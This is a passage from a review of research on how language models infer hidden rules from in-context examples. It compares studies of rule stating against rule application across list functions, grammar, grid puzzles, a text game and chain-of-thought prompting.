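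GPT-3.5 Turbo made more mistakes about the functions, so Liu and colleagues could compute the correlation between the two successes. It was 0.0013, where 1 means that they always go together and 0 means that neither helps to predict the other. Some of the correct answers may have been easy for reasons unrelated to the function. Unless repeats were excluded, about one test input in nine would already have appeared among the five pairs, and the model could have copied its output.

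They found much the same in a small invented language where *lug* means blue, *dax* means green, *bluf* means that the last colour appears twice, and *walm* means that it appears three times. "Dax walm" therefore translates as "green green green". GPT-4 Turbo usually gave the right meaning for the colour words (68% to 92% of the time, depending on the word and on how they selected the model's hypothesis). For the two repeat words, it was right at most 23% of the time. They then checked, word by word, whether the GPT models translated better when the models had the meaning right. The correlations ranged from −0.29 to 0.24, and only three differed reliably from zero, one of them negative.

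The last test was translation to and from Kalamang, a language of West Papua with fewer than 200 speakers and almost no text on the web. Here the correlation between correct guesses about words and translation quality was slightly positive, at 0.17 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 0.12 for GPT-4 Turbo. Liu and colleagues suspect that the models were copying a few correct words into translations that were otherwise wrong.

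They conclude that similar-looking prompts can lead a model to learn in very different ways. The rule and the answer came from separate runs, with nothing carried over between them, so a model that writes the right function in one run may not have computed it in the other. Noise in either measure would also push the correlations below the true relationship, and there was probably noise for models that often gave different hypotheses when asked again. But noise alone is unlikely to reduce a close relationship to 0.0013.

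### Working from nearby examples

In *MIRAGE*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) ran a larger comparison. Their rules change short lists of digits by adding items together, copying or swapping items, multiplying an item and adding a constant, or filling places with a fixed number. One rule turns [A, B, C] into [B + C, B + C, C], so [3, 4, 7] becomes [11, 11, 7]. They presented the same rules in four formats: plain lists, everyday situations such as trades, Python functions and strings of letters. After five demonstrations, the model had to either state the rule or give the output for a new input. The table gives the results for plain lists of three numbers.

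| Model | States the rule correctly | Gives the correct output |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 1% | 26% |
| Llama 3 8B | 15% | 30% |
| GPT-4o | 41% | 68% |
| GPT-4 | 47% | 68% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 44% | 79% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet must have given correct outputs on roughly a third of the problems or more without being able to state the rule. The gap between correct outputs and correctly stated rules appeared in nearly every format, though it was often smaller for longer lists. With lists of eight numbers, GPT-4 stated the rule slightly more often (46%) than it gave the correct output (42%).

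Part of the gap comes from the scoring, since a stated rule has to be right for every input and an output for only one. Task accuracy and raw accuracy differ in a similar way. Li and colleagues tried to rule out a difference in difficulty by changing one of three demonstrations so that it broke the rule. GPT-4o's accuracy fell by about three-quarters in both tasks, from 50% to 13% for rules and from 66% to 15% for outputs. This is good evidence that the correct outputs were not lucky guesses, but it doesn't show that the two tasks set the same standard, because a model with an almost correct rule would still get the output right and the rule wrong.

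A better argument comes from a prompt that made GPT-4o write the rule first and then apply it. On plain lists, it still stated 46% of the rules correctly, but only 56% of its outputs were correct, compared with 76% when it answered directly. If the direct answers had come from the rule the model writes down when asked, writing the rule first should not have lowered accuracy by 20 points. The direct answers came from something more accurate than the written rules.

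Li and colleagues propose that models rely on neighbours, meaning demonstrations whose numbers are close to those of the test input. They measured distance by the largest difference between corresponding numbers, so [3, 3, 7] is at distance 1 from [3, 4, 7]. With lists of five numbers and five random demonstrations, GPT-4o got 66% of outputs right. It got 84% when every demonstration was within distance 1 of the test input, and 49% when every number in every demonstration differed from its counterpart in the test input by more than 1.

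The effect is large, but neighbours cannot be the whole explanation. GPT-4o got all five numbers right in half of the cases that had no close example, which required something fairly general. Even when there is a close neighbour, such as [3, 3, 7] → [10, 10, 7] for the input [3, 4, 7], copying it gives the wrong answer. To get the right one, the model must also use part of the rule, namely that raising the second number by one raises the first two outputs by one. The altered demonstrations also suggest that the model used more than the nearest example, since it lost the right answer about three-quarters of the time, while a model that used only the closest of three would lose it about a third of the time.

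For cases that GPT-4o had answered correctly, Li and colleagues also tested it on other inputs with the same demonstrations. In one set-up, it got more than 90% right within distance 1 of the original input, but in another it got only about half right over the full range of inputs. They infer that the model's reasoning is local. But clustered demonstrations may also fit more than one rule. If the first number is 3 in every demonstration, "add the first number to the second" and "add 3 to the second" both fit, and *MIRAGE* could contain either rule. Even a perfect learner might choose the wrong one and then fail on distant inputs. Consistent with this, GPT-4o succeeded further from the original input when the demonstrations were more spread out.

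A model that has found a rule should also be able to apply it in a different format. When Li and colleagues gave the demonstrations in one format and the test in another, the models did worse than when both were in the same format. The drop was smaller between lists and Python functions, which look alike, than between either of these and the everyday situations. Either the models had no abstract rule, or they had one but failed to match the numbers in a list to the goods in a trade.

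### Grammar or word order

Instead of asking for the rule, experimenters can use test items on which rival rules give different answers. Mueller, Webson and colleagues (2023), in *In-context Learning Generalizes, But Not Always Robustly*, did this with English grammar. In one task, the model turned statements into questions after eight demonstrations. "The yaks near my salamanders have amused your unicorn" becomes "Have the yaks near my salamanders amused your unicorn?" This fits the grammatical rule, which moves the auxiliary verb of the main clause to the front. It also fits a rule about word order, which moves whichever auxiliary comes first. The two rules disagree on the sentence

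"My zebras that have admired the newt haven't observed the peacocks."

The grammatical rule moves "haven't", and the other rule moves "have". In a second task, the model changed verbs to the present tense, and each verb could agree with either its subject or the nearest noun.

Mueller and colleagues tested ten models from 2022 and 2023 in the GPT, PaLM and Llama 2 families. All but GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Turbo did well on sentences like those in the demonstrations. Accuracy on the deciding sentences varied widely, and model size did not explain the differences. Models pretrained on more code tended to do better, perhaps because code is full of nested structure. Not all the errors followed the word-order rule. Many fitted a third rule, which moves the auxiliary that isn't negated. In the zebra sentence, that auxiliary is also "have".

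Since the demonstrations fit all three rules, the results reflect biases the models already had. The models had been trained on enormous amounts of English, in which questions follow the grammatical rule without exception, yet some still did not favour it. Mueller and colleagues point out that their test cannot identify the cause of an error. A model may represent the structure of a sentence but still rely on word order, or it may not represent the structure at all.

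Reasoning models can still use unintended rules. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) tested models on ConceptARC, 480 puzzles in which a rule transforms coloured grids. They asked for the rule and the output grid in the same reply. OpenAI's o3 solved 77% of the puzzles when it received the grids as numbers, against 73% for people, who saw pictures. Unlike in the tests by Liu and colleagues, the stated rules matched the answers, in over 90% of the replies that the team examined. But the models' rules were often not the intended ones. In one puzzle, the answer is the colour in the middle of the input. Claude Sonnet 4 instead listed the rarest colour codes, sorted them and took the second smallest, which gave the right colour.

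People gave the intended rule considerably more often. Beger and colleagues therefore think the accuracy figures overestimate the models' humanlike abstraction. When the puzzles were presented as pictures, accuracy underestimated this abstraction, because the models often described the right rule and then drew the wrong grid. Claude's rule about colour codes is a real rule that fits the demonstrations, so the model did perform induction in the strong sense, although a person would regard the pattern it found as a coincidence.

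### Acting on a rule in a game

Zheng, Misra and colleagues (2026) designed HERO'S JOURNEY, a text-based adventure game, so that the demonstrations would be enough to infer a hidden rule and the model would have to act on what it inferred. In a typical episode, the player must defeat a guardian who has a class, such as ranger, and a role, such as prophet. The player goes to a shop, buys a weapon, travels to the guardian and attacks. The rule connects the guardian's class and role to what is needed. The player can infer it only from the demonstrations, which are accounts of earlier episodes mixed with four irrelevant ones.

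In the four attribute tasks, the rule determines which weapon works. In the four procedural tasks, it determines an extra step, such as performing a ritual before buying the weapon or drinking a potion afterwards. To make the rules identifiable, Zheng and colleagues controlled which combinations of traits appear in the demonstrations. Suppose that class determines a weapon's size and role determines its colour. If the player sees only that a ranger prophet requires a large red weapon and a captain chirurgeon a short purple one, the player cannot tell which trait determines which property. The demonstrations must also include guardians who share one trait and differ in the other. These demonstrations are enough only if the player considers rules of roughly the right kind, because the prompt does not describe what forms the rule can take.

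The main measure, efficient success, multiplies the share of episodes won by an efficiency score:

efficiency = (n/t − 1) / (n − 1)

Here n is the number of attempts needed to try every option, and t is the number the player used. A player who succeeds at the first attempt scores 1, and one who succeeds only after trying every option scores 0. With five options, a player who succeeds at the second attempt scores 0.375. The other measure is how well the player can state the rule. A language model graded the players' statements from 0 to 1, and its grades agreed with those of two human raters about as well as the raters agreed with each other.

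The table compares people with GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI that had the highest average on both measures. The random search column, calculated from the formula, gives the average efficiency of a player who tries the options in random order without repeats or wasted moves.

| Hidden rule | Efficient success: random search | Efficient success: GPT-OSS-120B | Efficient success: people | Stating the rule: GPT-OSS-120B | Stating the rule: people |
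|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapon: class and role each add to its size | 0.32 | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.47 | 0.71 |
| Weapon: class sets the size, role the colour | 0.23 | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Weapon: class decides whether role sets size or colour | 0.29 | 0.38 | 0.57 | 0.20 | 0.64 |
| Weapon: class sets the size, but one role overrides it | 0.36 | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.42 | 1.00 |
| Step: class and role each add to the number of rituals | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.61 | 0.45 | 0.71 |
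| Step: class sets the action, role the timing | 0.36 | 0.03 | 0.57 | 0.42 | 0.57 |
| Step: class decides whether role sets action or timing | 0.42 | 0.26 | 0.62 | 0.00 | 0.57 |
| Step: class sets action and timing, but one role overrides them | 0.36 | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.71 |

On average, people led by 13 percentage points on efficient success and by 30 on stating the rule. The lead on efficient success comes from the procedural tasks. On the attribute tasks, GPT-OSS-120B averaged 0.71 and people 0.68, partly because people lost points by mistyping names or going to the wrong place. On the procedural tasks, the model averaged 0.30, lower than random search.

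These comparisons are rough. Only seven people took part, and they played one version of each task, while the models played 20. The models were also small or mid-sized by 2026 standards: GPT-OSS-120B, GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 3.1 Flash, Llama 4 Maverick, Qwen3.5-27B and Olmo 3.1 32B. Zheng and colleagues limited each reply to 512 tokens, which leaves little room for reasoning. We therefore cannot infer from these results how the leading systems would do.

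### Rule or copying?

Across the 48 combinations of model and task, the correlation between efficient success and stating the rule was 0.54. It was 0.72 for the attribute tasks and 0.36 for the procedural ones, where it could be due to chance. For people it was 0.85. These figures don't contradict Liu and colleagues' near-zero result, because Liu and colleagues compared individual items within one model, while Zheng and colleagues compared averages. Averages will correlate if some models are better at both playing and stating the rule, or if some tasks make both easier, even if the rule a model states has no influence on how it plays.

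In a more informative test, Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-OSS-120B none, a third, two-thirds, all or twice the number of relevant demonstrations needed to identify the rule. In four of the eight tasks, efficient success rose until the evidence was sufficient and then levelled off. A model that merely benefited from more text or more practice with the format should have kept improving. Replacing the names of the traits and objects with meaningless ones also made little difference, so the models were not relying on associations from pretraining.

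In the task where class decides whether role sets the weapon's size or colour, efficient success instead peaked at an intermediate amount of evidence and then fell. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to copying. If one of the weapons shown in the demonstrations is right, a player who picks among them at random succeeds half the time when there are two, but only one time in six when there are six. The models' scores followed the chance of success by copying more closely than they followed the amount of evidence about the rule.

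When class sets a weapon's size and role sets its colour, the weapon needed in the test never appears in the demonstrations. The best results on this task were 0.93 for GPT-5.4-mini and 0.91 for GPT-OSS-120B, against 0.23 for random search. These models must have combined the size from one demonstration with the colour from another, as the rule requires, rather than copied a whole weapon. Even so, GPT-5.4-mini scored only 0.60 for stating the rule.

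Some models scored close to zero for stating the rules but still had moderate efficient success. Zheng and colleagues take this as a sign of copying or other shortcuts, but trial and error is enough to produce some of these scores. Qwen3.5-27B scored 0.00 for stating the rule about the number of rituals and 0.41 for efficient success, almost exactly the average for random search. A model can also find the rule and still have low efficient success. GPT-5.4-mini scored 27 points higher on procedural tasks when it only had to name the extra step than when it had to play the episode.

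### Rules that people cannot state

One objection to all these comparisons is that people also follow rules they cannot state, as children do with English plurals. A model that fails to state a rule may still have found it.

The objection applies better to grammar than to puzzles. People acquire grammar over years without trying to, but when they solve a puzzle with a handful of examples, they usually look for a rule deliberately. *Exploring Human Behavior During Abstract Rule Inference and Problem Solving* (2026) notes that they can often give a coherent, if imperfect, explanation of their reasoning. In HERO'S JOURNEY, people who could state the rule generally played efficiently, and those who could not generally did not. A model that plays well but cannot state the rule is unlike most of the people who played the same game. This doesn't prove that the model lacks the rule, because language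 models may have less access to their own computations than people have to their deliberate reasoning.

Stating the rule correctly does not prove that the model uses it to answer, either. GPT-4 Turbo could state linear functions that it failed to use when answering directly, and models sometimes reach a correct answer after giving a wrong explanation. A model's description of a rule is another output that itself needs to be explained.

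Transfer to new inputs is better evidence, since it does not depend on what the model can put into words. Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) generated 1,600 new grid puzzles for *ConceptARC at Scale*, each with three demonstrations and ten test inputs. The most accurate model, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63% of the test inputs right, but every model got all ten right in fewer than 24% of the puzzles. If a model with 63% accuracy made its errors independently, it would get all ten right in only about 1% of the puzzles. A rate anywhere near 24% means that the errors cluster, and that in a sizeable minority of puzzles the model has a method that works on every test input. In many of the others, it must have had a method that works only on some.

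Ten random inputs may still miss the cases where two rules give different answers. The sentences Mueller and colleagues chose are more efficient, because a single one can distinguish the grammatical rule from the alternative. But the experimenter has to think of the alternative first, and nobody would have designed a test for Claude's rule about the second-smallest rare colour.

### Looking for the rule inside the model

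A researcher with access to a model's activations can look for the rule in them. Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, found that this evidence can mislead too. They arranged unrelated words on a hidden line or square grid and gave the model a long sequence in which each word was followed by one of its neighbours. Over the sequence, the model's activations come to mirror the layout, and neighbouring words get similar vectors. They confirmed this in three Gemma 3 models and OLMo 2 13B, then tested whether the models could use the layout.

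The models could use the layout to continue the sequence. But when the sequence was in the user's message and the model had to name a possible next word in its reply, only a few formatting tokens later, accuracy fell sharply, even though the layout was just as clear in the activations. A harder test added examples of a simple rule, such as "go from each word to the one two steps below it", and then gave a new word. The models generally did poorly, reaching at most about 40% on the small grid. When the prompt listed the coordinates of every word, some models exceeded 75% on the same grid, so those models could learn the rule itself from the examples.

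Lepori and colleagues call a representation deployable if it causally affects the model's response, and inert if it is present but does not. They conclude that the layouts were largely inert. Four reasoning models from 2025 (GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and two versions of Gemini 2.5) did better on lines, but their accuracy collapsed on grids. Both Gemini models answered almost perfectly when given the coordinates.

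This strengthens the earlier caution about Akyürek and colleagues' probes, and the same caution applies to newer models. Mondorf and colleagues found that models' representations of grid puzzles cluster by operation, such as recolouring or removing objects. By itself, this clustering shows that the models distinguish the operations, but not whether they use that distinction to answer.

To find out whether a model uses a representation, a researcher has to change it and see whether the output changes. Suppose a model has seen demonstrations of y = 2x, and part of its activations seems to encode the slope. The researcher replaces that part with the corresponding activations from a prompt about y = 3x. If the model now answers 12 for 4 and 21 for 7, and also triples inputs far from the demonstrations, then that part encodes the slope and the model uses it. If only the answers near the demonstrations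 change, the model was probably estimating from nearby examples. Lepori and colleagues did not intervene in this way, so their evidence that the model does not use the layouts is indirect. Outside researchers cannot run this test on closed models because they cannot see the activations, so the best evidence available for those models is how they respond to well-chosen new inputs.

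## Is the weak point finding the rule or applying it?

Suppose the demonstrations in a prompt show lists of numbers being sorted from smallest to largest, and the model turns [8, 3, 8, 5] into [3, 5, 8]. It may have inferred the wrong rule, "sort the list and remove duplicates", or it may have inferred the right rule and dropped an 8 while applying it. An ordinary few-shot test marks the answer wrong in both cases, so the score can't distinguish a failure of rule induction from a failure of rule application. Averaging scores over many tasks doesn't solve this problem. Leaving lucky guesses aside, a model that finds the rule in 60% of tasks and then applies it correctly 70% of the time gets 42% of its answers right, as does a model with those two rates swapped.

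To test rule-finding alone, researchers have the model write its rule in a form that a computer can run, such as a Python function or a grammar. A program called an interpreter then applies the rule exactly to each test input, so any wrong output must come from the rule as the model wrote it. To test application alone, they put the correct rule in the prompt and ask the model for the output.

### Proposing rules and checking them by program

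Qiu and colleagues built the interpreter into a loop:

1. **Propose.** The model reads the demonstrations and writes N candidate rules.
2. **Score.** The interpreter applies each rule to the inputs in the demonstrations. A rule's score is the share of the outputs it reproduces.
3. **Select.** The rule with the highest score goes forward.
4. **Refine.** If that rule still fails on some demonstrations, the model receives them, together with the expected outputs and the outputs the rule gave. It then proposes N new rules.

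The loop ends when a rule reproduces every demonstration, or after T rounds.

They ran the loop with the June 2023 version of GPT-4 on the MiniSCAN, List Functions, ACRE and MiniARC datasets. In ACRE, the model sees which groups of objects turn on a light and has to work out which objects are responsible. MiniARC consists of puzzles like those in ConceptARC, on five-by-five grids. For MiniSCAN, the model wrote a grammar, which a parser applied. For List Functions and MiniARC, it wrote rules in English, which GPT-4 then translated into Python without seeing the demonstrations. The table gives task accuracy, the share of tasks in which every unseen item was right. The last column uses the same rules as the column before it, but GPT-4 had to apply them itself.

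| Dataset | Direct answers | One rule, no refinement | One rule per round, up to three rounds | Five rules per round, up to three rounds | The same rules, applied by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACRE | 28% | 45% | 47% | 59% | 47% |
| MiniSCAN | 0% | 46% | 95% | 85% | 0% |
| List Functions | 40% | 42% | 53% | 61% | 50% |
| MiniARC | 14% | 4% | 7% | 15% | 5% |

On MiniSCAN, GPT-4 never got a whole task right by answering directly, but with refinement it wrote a fully successful grammar in 95% of tasks. When it had to apply its own grammars, task accuracy was again zero, and asking it to think step by step made no difference. Qiu and colleagues find this puzzling because people who have worked out a rule can usually use it.

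The score of zero overstates the failure. Raw accuracy fell from 93% when the parser applied the grammars to 68% when GPT-4 did. With ten items per task and independent errors, 68% accuracy would leave only about 2% of tasks fully right. So GPT-4 applied its grammars correctly in most cases, but too unreliably for a task that needs precise behaviour. It had scored 62% when given the 14 demonstrations without a grammar, so errors in applying the rules could account for most of its original failure on this dataset.

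The 95% also needs qualification, because Qiu and colleagues specified the format of the grammar in the prompt and gave an example, a rule that turns "A twice" into "A A". All 100 tasks also seem to use a single grammar with different made-up words. GPT-4 therefore had strong hints about the form of the rules, yet it still needed the parser's corrections in about half the tasks. With one proposal and no refinement, its task accuracy fell from 46% to 38% when the outputs were made-up words instead of colour names, although the grammar was the same.

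Weaker models could not find the grammar even with the loop. GPT-3.5 reached 8% on MiniSCAN, Claude 2 reached 13% and Llama 2 70B got nothing right.

MiniARC is the one dataset where writing rules did not help. The best version of the loop had about the same task accuracy as direct answers, and much lower raw accuracy (19% against 33%). GPT-4 often proposed poor rules. In one puzzle, a yellow shape falls to the bottom of the grid, and any row it completes disappears, as in Tetris. People described the rule in roughly those terms, but GPT-4 listed conditions about individual cells and their neighbours. On other tasks, it tended to refine its rules with small repairs, such as changing "remove the value 2" to "remove the value 6 if present, otherwise remove 2". Repairs like this will rarely correct a first guess that is the wrong kind of rule.

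In another version, GPT-4 also replaced the interpreter inside the loop, checking its own rules and producing the final outputs. Task accuracy on MiniSCAN was again zero. This complicates the question, because finding a rule partly depends on applying it. A model tests a candidate rule by running it on the demonstrations, and if it makes mistakes in doing so, it will reject good rules and keep bad ones.

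The interpreter makes no such mistakes, but it relies on correct demonstrations. When Qiu and colleagues corrupted one of the eight demonstrations in each List Functions task, GPT-3.5's task accuracy with the loop fell from 36% to 16%, and Claude 2's from 36% to 13%. The loop may be partly responsible, because the true rule cannot reproduce a corrupted output, so the feedback marks it as a failure and the model looks for another rule. GPT-4 with a single proposal and no refinement lost only about four points.

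### Where the answers get lost

*Hypothesis Search* (Wang, Zelikman and colleagues, 2023) used a similar method on 100 puzzles from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), the larger collection on which MiniARC is based. GPT-4 wrote 64 possible rules in English for each puzzle and condensed them to eight. It then wrote eight programs for each of these and had up to three chances to correct them. This solved 30% of the puzzles, compared with 17% when GPT-4 answered directly.

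Human annotators found a correct rule among the 64 candidates for only 49 of the 100 puzzles. When GPT-4 received the correct candidate for those 49, it wrote a working program for 33. So GPT-4 failed to find the rule in about half the puzzles, and failed to turn it into code in a third of the rest.

In a further test, GPT-4 worked from rules written by people. It solved 45% of the puzzles when it turned these rules into programs, but only 19% when it had to produce the output grid without a program. Having the right rule in words barely helped it unless a computer executed the rule. Even with a human-written rule and an interpreter, it failed on more than half the puzzles. A person can follow "extend the shape" by looking at the grid, but a program must specify exactly which cells belong to the shape and how far to extend it. Putting a rule into exact terms is a separate task from finding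 or executing it, and tests that use an interpreter count a failure at this step as a failure to find the rule.

Two years later, Parab, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of Error Sources in LLM-based Hypothesis Search for Few-Shot Rule Induction*, repeated the procedure with GPT-4o on 100 list functions. At least one of the 64 candidate rules was correct in 46.4% of trials. Condensing the candidates to eight lost about a quarter of the correct ones. When a correct rule survived, the resulting program gave the right output for the test item 95.9% of the time. Parab and colleagues conclude that finding the rule is the main bottleneck.

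Their figures support this, with two reservations. First, the number of demonstrations rose from none on the first trial to ten on the last, so in some trials nobody could have identified the rule. People given the same sequence of trials learned functions at about the same pace as the full procedure. Second, the programs got 62% of test items right, although the rule was correct in only 46.4% of trials. GPT-4o saw the demonstrations again while writing the programs, so it could have found some of the rules at that stage. With only one test item per trial, a wrong program could also sometimes be right by luck. The method of Qiu and colleagues separates the stages more cleanly, because their translator never saw the demonstrations and had to rely on the written rule.

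### Is induction the easy part?

Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Inductive or Deductive?*, came to nearly the opposite conclusion. They compared models on four kinds of task:

- **Addition in different number bases.** In base 9, for instance, 7 + 5 is 13, meaning one nine and three units.
- **Word order.** The model identifies the subject, verb and object in sentences such as "shirts sue hates".
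- **Directions.** The model gives the coordinates of objects in a room, sometimes after a change in which way north, south, east and west point.
- **Ciphers.** In one, the letters of each word are in alphabetical order, so "school" becomes "chloos". In another, the Caesar cipher, every letter moves a fixed number of places along the alphabet.

To test deduction, they stated the rule and gave no examples. To test induction, they used SolverLearner, a method in which the model sees eight examples and writes a general solution, usually a Python function, for an interpreter to run. They also tried ordinary few-shot prompting. The table gives some of the results for the November 2023 version of GPT-4.

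| Task | Rule stated, direct answer | Eight examples, direct answer | Eight examples, SolverLearner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, base 10 | 100% | 55% | 100% |
| Addition, base 9 | 70% | 27% | 100% |
| Addition, base 11 | 55% | 26% | 100% |
| Word order: object, subject, verb | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Directions, normal | 12% | 100% | 100% |
| Directions, shuffled | 4% | 33% | 100% |
| Cipher, alphabetical order | 73% | 75% | 100% |
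| Cipher, Caesar | 0% | 58% | 100% |

SolverLearner scored 100% with GPT-4 on every variant, including those not shown in the table. Cheng and colleagues conclude that language models are remarkably good at induction and that deduction is harder for them.

Their best evidence for the second half of this claim comes from a smaller experiment with GPT-3.5. They gave it correct code for the addition problems and asked it to work out what the code would return. Python made no mistakes running the same code, but GPT-3.5 was right 93% of the time in base 10 and only 20% in base 9. GPT-3.5 already had the rule in explicit form, so its errors came from applying the rule, and it made far more of them in the less familiar base.

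The perfect scores for induction are largely due to the choice of tasks. In the arithmetic prompt, Cheng and colleagues state that the base is unknown and ask the model to determine it. One of their examples is 76 + 76 = 174. In the last column, six plus six is twelve, which is written as a 4 with one carried. The base must therefore be 12 − 4, or 8, so a single example is enough to find it. The model then only has to write a function for addition in base 8. The word-order task also has few possible answers, since a subject, a verb and an object can come in only six orders.

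Cheng and colleagues chose tasks like these so that only one function would fit the examples. They acknowledge that the arithmetic task would become overwhelmingly complex if the model had to consider every rule that fits, rather than just different number bases. The task they measured is better described as picking out one of a few known possibilities, which is an easy kind of induction.

Some of the deduction scores are also hard to interpret. Without examples, GPT-4 got only 12% right with the normal directions, even though the rule that east is to the right is familiar. The expected answers place each object against a wall, so an object on the east side of a 500-by-500 room is at (500, 250), but the instructions do not mention this convention. With eight examples, which show the convention, GPT-4 scored 100%. The low score is probably due to the missing convention rather than poor deduction.

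The results for other models were much less one-sided. Claude 3 Sonnet scored zero on base-8 addition with SolverLearner, but 71% when it was told the base and answered directly. On the alphabetical cipher, it scored 13% with SolverLearner and 56% with the rule stated. However, it answered the direction problems perfectly from eight examples without writing a program, even when the directions were shuffled. GPT-3.5's programs failed completely on four of the seven direction systems and on the Caesar cipher. So induction was easy and application hard for GPT-4 on these tasks, but the other two models sometimes showed the reverse.

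### Larger sets of possible rules

In *InductionBench*, too, the models were told what kind of rule to look for, and a program applied the rule they proposed. The main difference from the arithmetic task is the number of candidates, which reaches about 40 million with five letters, a window of four and three rules. On a set of 1,080 functions with five to eight letters, none of the models Hua and colleagues ranked, including o3-mini, solved any function with a window of four, and these were failures to find the rule rather than to apply it.

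*Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?* (Sun and Saparov, 2025) tests whether a model prefers the simplest rule that fits, which the other studies mostly leave out. Each problem describes a small invented world. For example, rompuses and sarpers are both kinds of dalpist. Amy is a rompus, Pamela is a sarper, Jerry is a dalpist, and all three are rainy. The model has to propose hypotheses that explain these observations. The simplest is "dalpists are rainy", which covers all three, but "rompuses are rainy, sarpers are rainy and Jerry is rainy" also explains them.

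Sun and Saparov therefore use two measures of accuracy. An answer is weakly correct if it explains every observation, and strongly correct if it matches the simplest explanation. They also compute a quality score:

quality = (average uses per proposed hypothesis) / (average uses per hypothesis in the simplest explanation)

Each appearance of a hypothesis in the proof of an observation counts as one use. The score is zero if any observation remains unexplained. "Dalpists are rainy" appears in three proofs, so it scores 3/3 = 1. In the longer answer, each of the three hypotheses appears in one proof, for a score of 1/3.

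With one hidden fact and a single level of categories, every model was more than 80% accurate on both measures. Problems with several hidden facts were harder. In the main comparison, adding a second level of categories cut accuracy from above 80% to below 50% for every model except GPT-4o, although the average number of facts to find rose only from 3.0 to 3.5. Deeper hierarchies lowered accuracy further. The hypotheses were always simple, such as "all dalpists are rainy", but the models had more categories to choose from and more observations to sort.

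Sun and Saparov compared o3 and GPT-5.4 separately with Llama 3 70B. Both did better than Llama on every measure. With shallow hierarchies, they often explained nearly all the observations but matched the simplest explanation noticeably less often, and this gap persisted as the hierarchies deepened. In a manual review of errors, Sun and Saparov found models that reversed a relation (proposing that all mammals are cats), added unnecessary hypotheses, or repeated an observation as its own explanation.

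The gap between the two measures isn't purely a lack of ability, because Sun and Saparov's example prompts ask for hypotheses that explain all the observations, not for the simplest ones. The longer answer about Amy, Pamela and Jerry is more cautious, since it makes no claim about other kinds of dalpist. A model that gives it has made no logical mistake, but it has generalised less than the evidence supports, and a rule that covers only the cases already seen is of little use for new ones. This qualification doesn't apply to the fall in weak accuracy, because an answer that leaves observations unexplained fails the task as stated.

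### What makes a rule hard to find or hard to apply

These results conflict less than their authors' conclusions do. Whether finding the rule is difficult depends mainly on how likely the model is to propose it, which combines the number of possible rules with how familiar the right one is. If a model proposes the right rule with probability p on each independent attempt, and an interpreter can recognise it, the chance of success after N attempts is

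1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

If each attempt independently has probability p of being right, the chance that at least one of 64 attempts is right is 47% when p = 1% and 0.6% when p = 0.01%. When the only unknown is a number base, p is close to 1 for a strong model, so one attempt is enough. For ARC puzzles, p varies widely between puzzles, so 64 attempts help with some but not others. For a function with a window of four, more attempts are unlikely to help much unless each one uses the mistakes in the previous one.

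The difficulty of applying a rule depends more on how many steps it takes. At an error rate of 2% per step, a model completes 30 steps without a mistake only 55% of the time. Identifying the subject of a three-word sentence takes very little work, and GPT-4 did it perfectly once it knew the word order. It often made mistakes on MiniSCAN commands, which can require several nested rules. Familiarity also affects application, since GPT-3.5 had the same code for base 9 as for base 10.

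Whether finding or applying the rule is harder also depends on the model. In *HERO'S JOURNEY*, GPT-5.4-mini did better at naming the extra step than at playing the episode, but Zheng and colleagues found that Qwen3.5-27B did 11 points worse when it only had to name the step.

Much of the evidence that models apply rules poorly comes from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 working without tools. When a rule can be written as a short program, a user can now avoid most of those errors by having the model write and run the program, which treats every input the same way, however long. But running the program can only reject rules that fail on a demonstration. In MiniSCAN, five proposals per round gave worse results than one (85% against 95%). Qiu and colleagues suspect that with more proposals to choose from, the loop selected grammars that fitted the 14 demonstrations but failed on new commands.

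## When does chain-of-thought help a model induce a rule, and when does it hurt?

Running a rule as a program avoids most errors in applying it, but only if the model can write the rule as code. Chain-of-thought applies more widely, because the model can write out its intermediate steps in ordinary language. It can raise accuracy on mathematics problems by more than 50 percentage points. But several studies from 2025 found that it made answers worse when the model first had to find the rule in a set of examples.

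The term "chain-of-thought" covers two different set-ups. Wei and colleagues (2022) put worked steps into the demonstrations. *Beyond the Prompt in Large Language Models* (2026) describes these steps as blueprints for the stages between question and answer. In most of the studies with negative results, researchers give the model only input-output pairs as demonstrations and instruct it to reason before it answers.

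This difference is crucial for induction. Suppose the hidden rule is to reverse a list and drop the first item of the result. A bare demonstration is [4, 7, 2] → [7, 4]. A worked one adds that the reversed list is [2, 7, 4] and that removing its first item leaves [7, 4], which reveals the rule. The model then only has to imitate the steps, whereas with bare pairs it has to come up with them itself, starting with a guess at the rule. The two set-ups also differ in long prompts. *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* (2026) reports that patterns known from prompts with many bare pairs do not hold when the demonstrations contain reasoning.

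### Why written steps should help

In the parity task again, the goal is to decide whether a string of 0s and 1s has an even number of zeros. On paper, a person can write "even" or "odd" after each digit, so that 01001 gives odd, odd, even, odd, odd. Each step depends only on the previous word and the next digit, so a longer string just takes more steps. A model can work the same way, because each word it writes becomes part of the text it reads before writing the next.

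A model that answers directly has to do all this before its first word. The number of layers limits how many operations it can carry out one after another, and this limit doesn't grow with the number of digits. For parity, the layers can get around the limit by combining digits in pairs, then pairs of pairs, so ten rounds are enough for 1,000 digits. They can also count all the zeros at once and check whether the total is even. But the model must have learned one of these methods in pretraining, and the method has to be exact, because changing any single digit changes the answer. If the model writes out the steps, it needs only an operation that it almost certainly knows already.

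They also carry a risk, since a mistake in one step affects all the later ones. If the model makes a mistake at each step with probability ε, its final answer for n digits is right with probability

[1 + (1 − 2ε)ⁿ] / 2

because two mistakes cancel out. With ε = 1%, this is 85% for 17 digits and 57% for 100.

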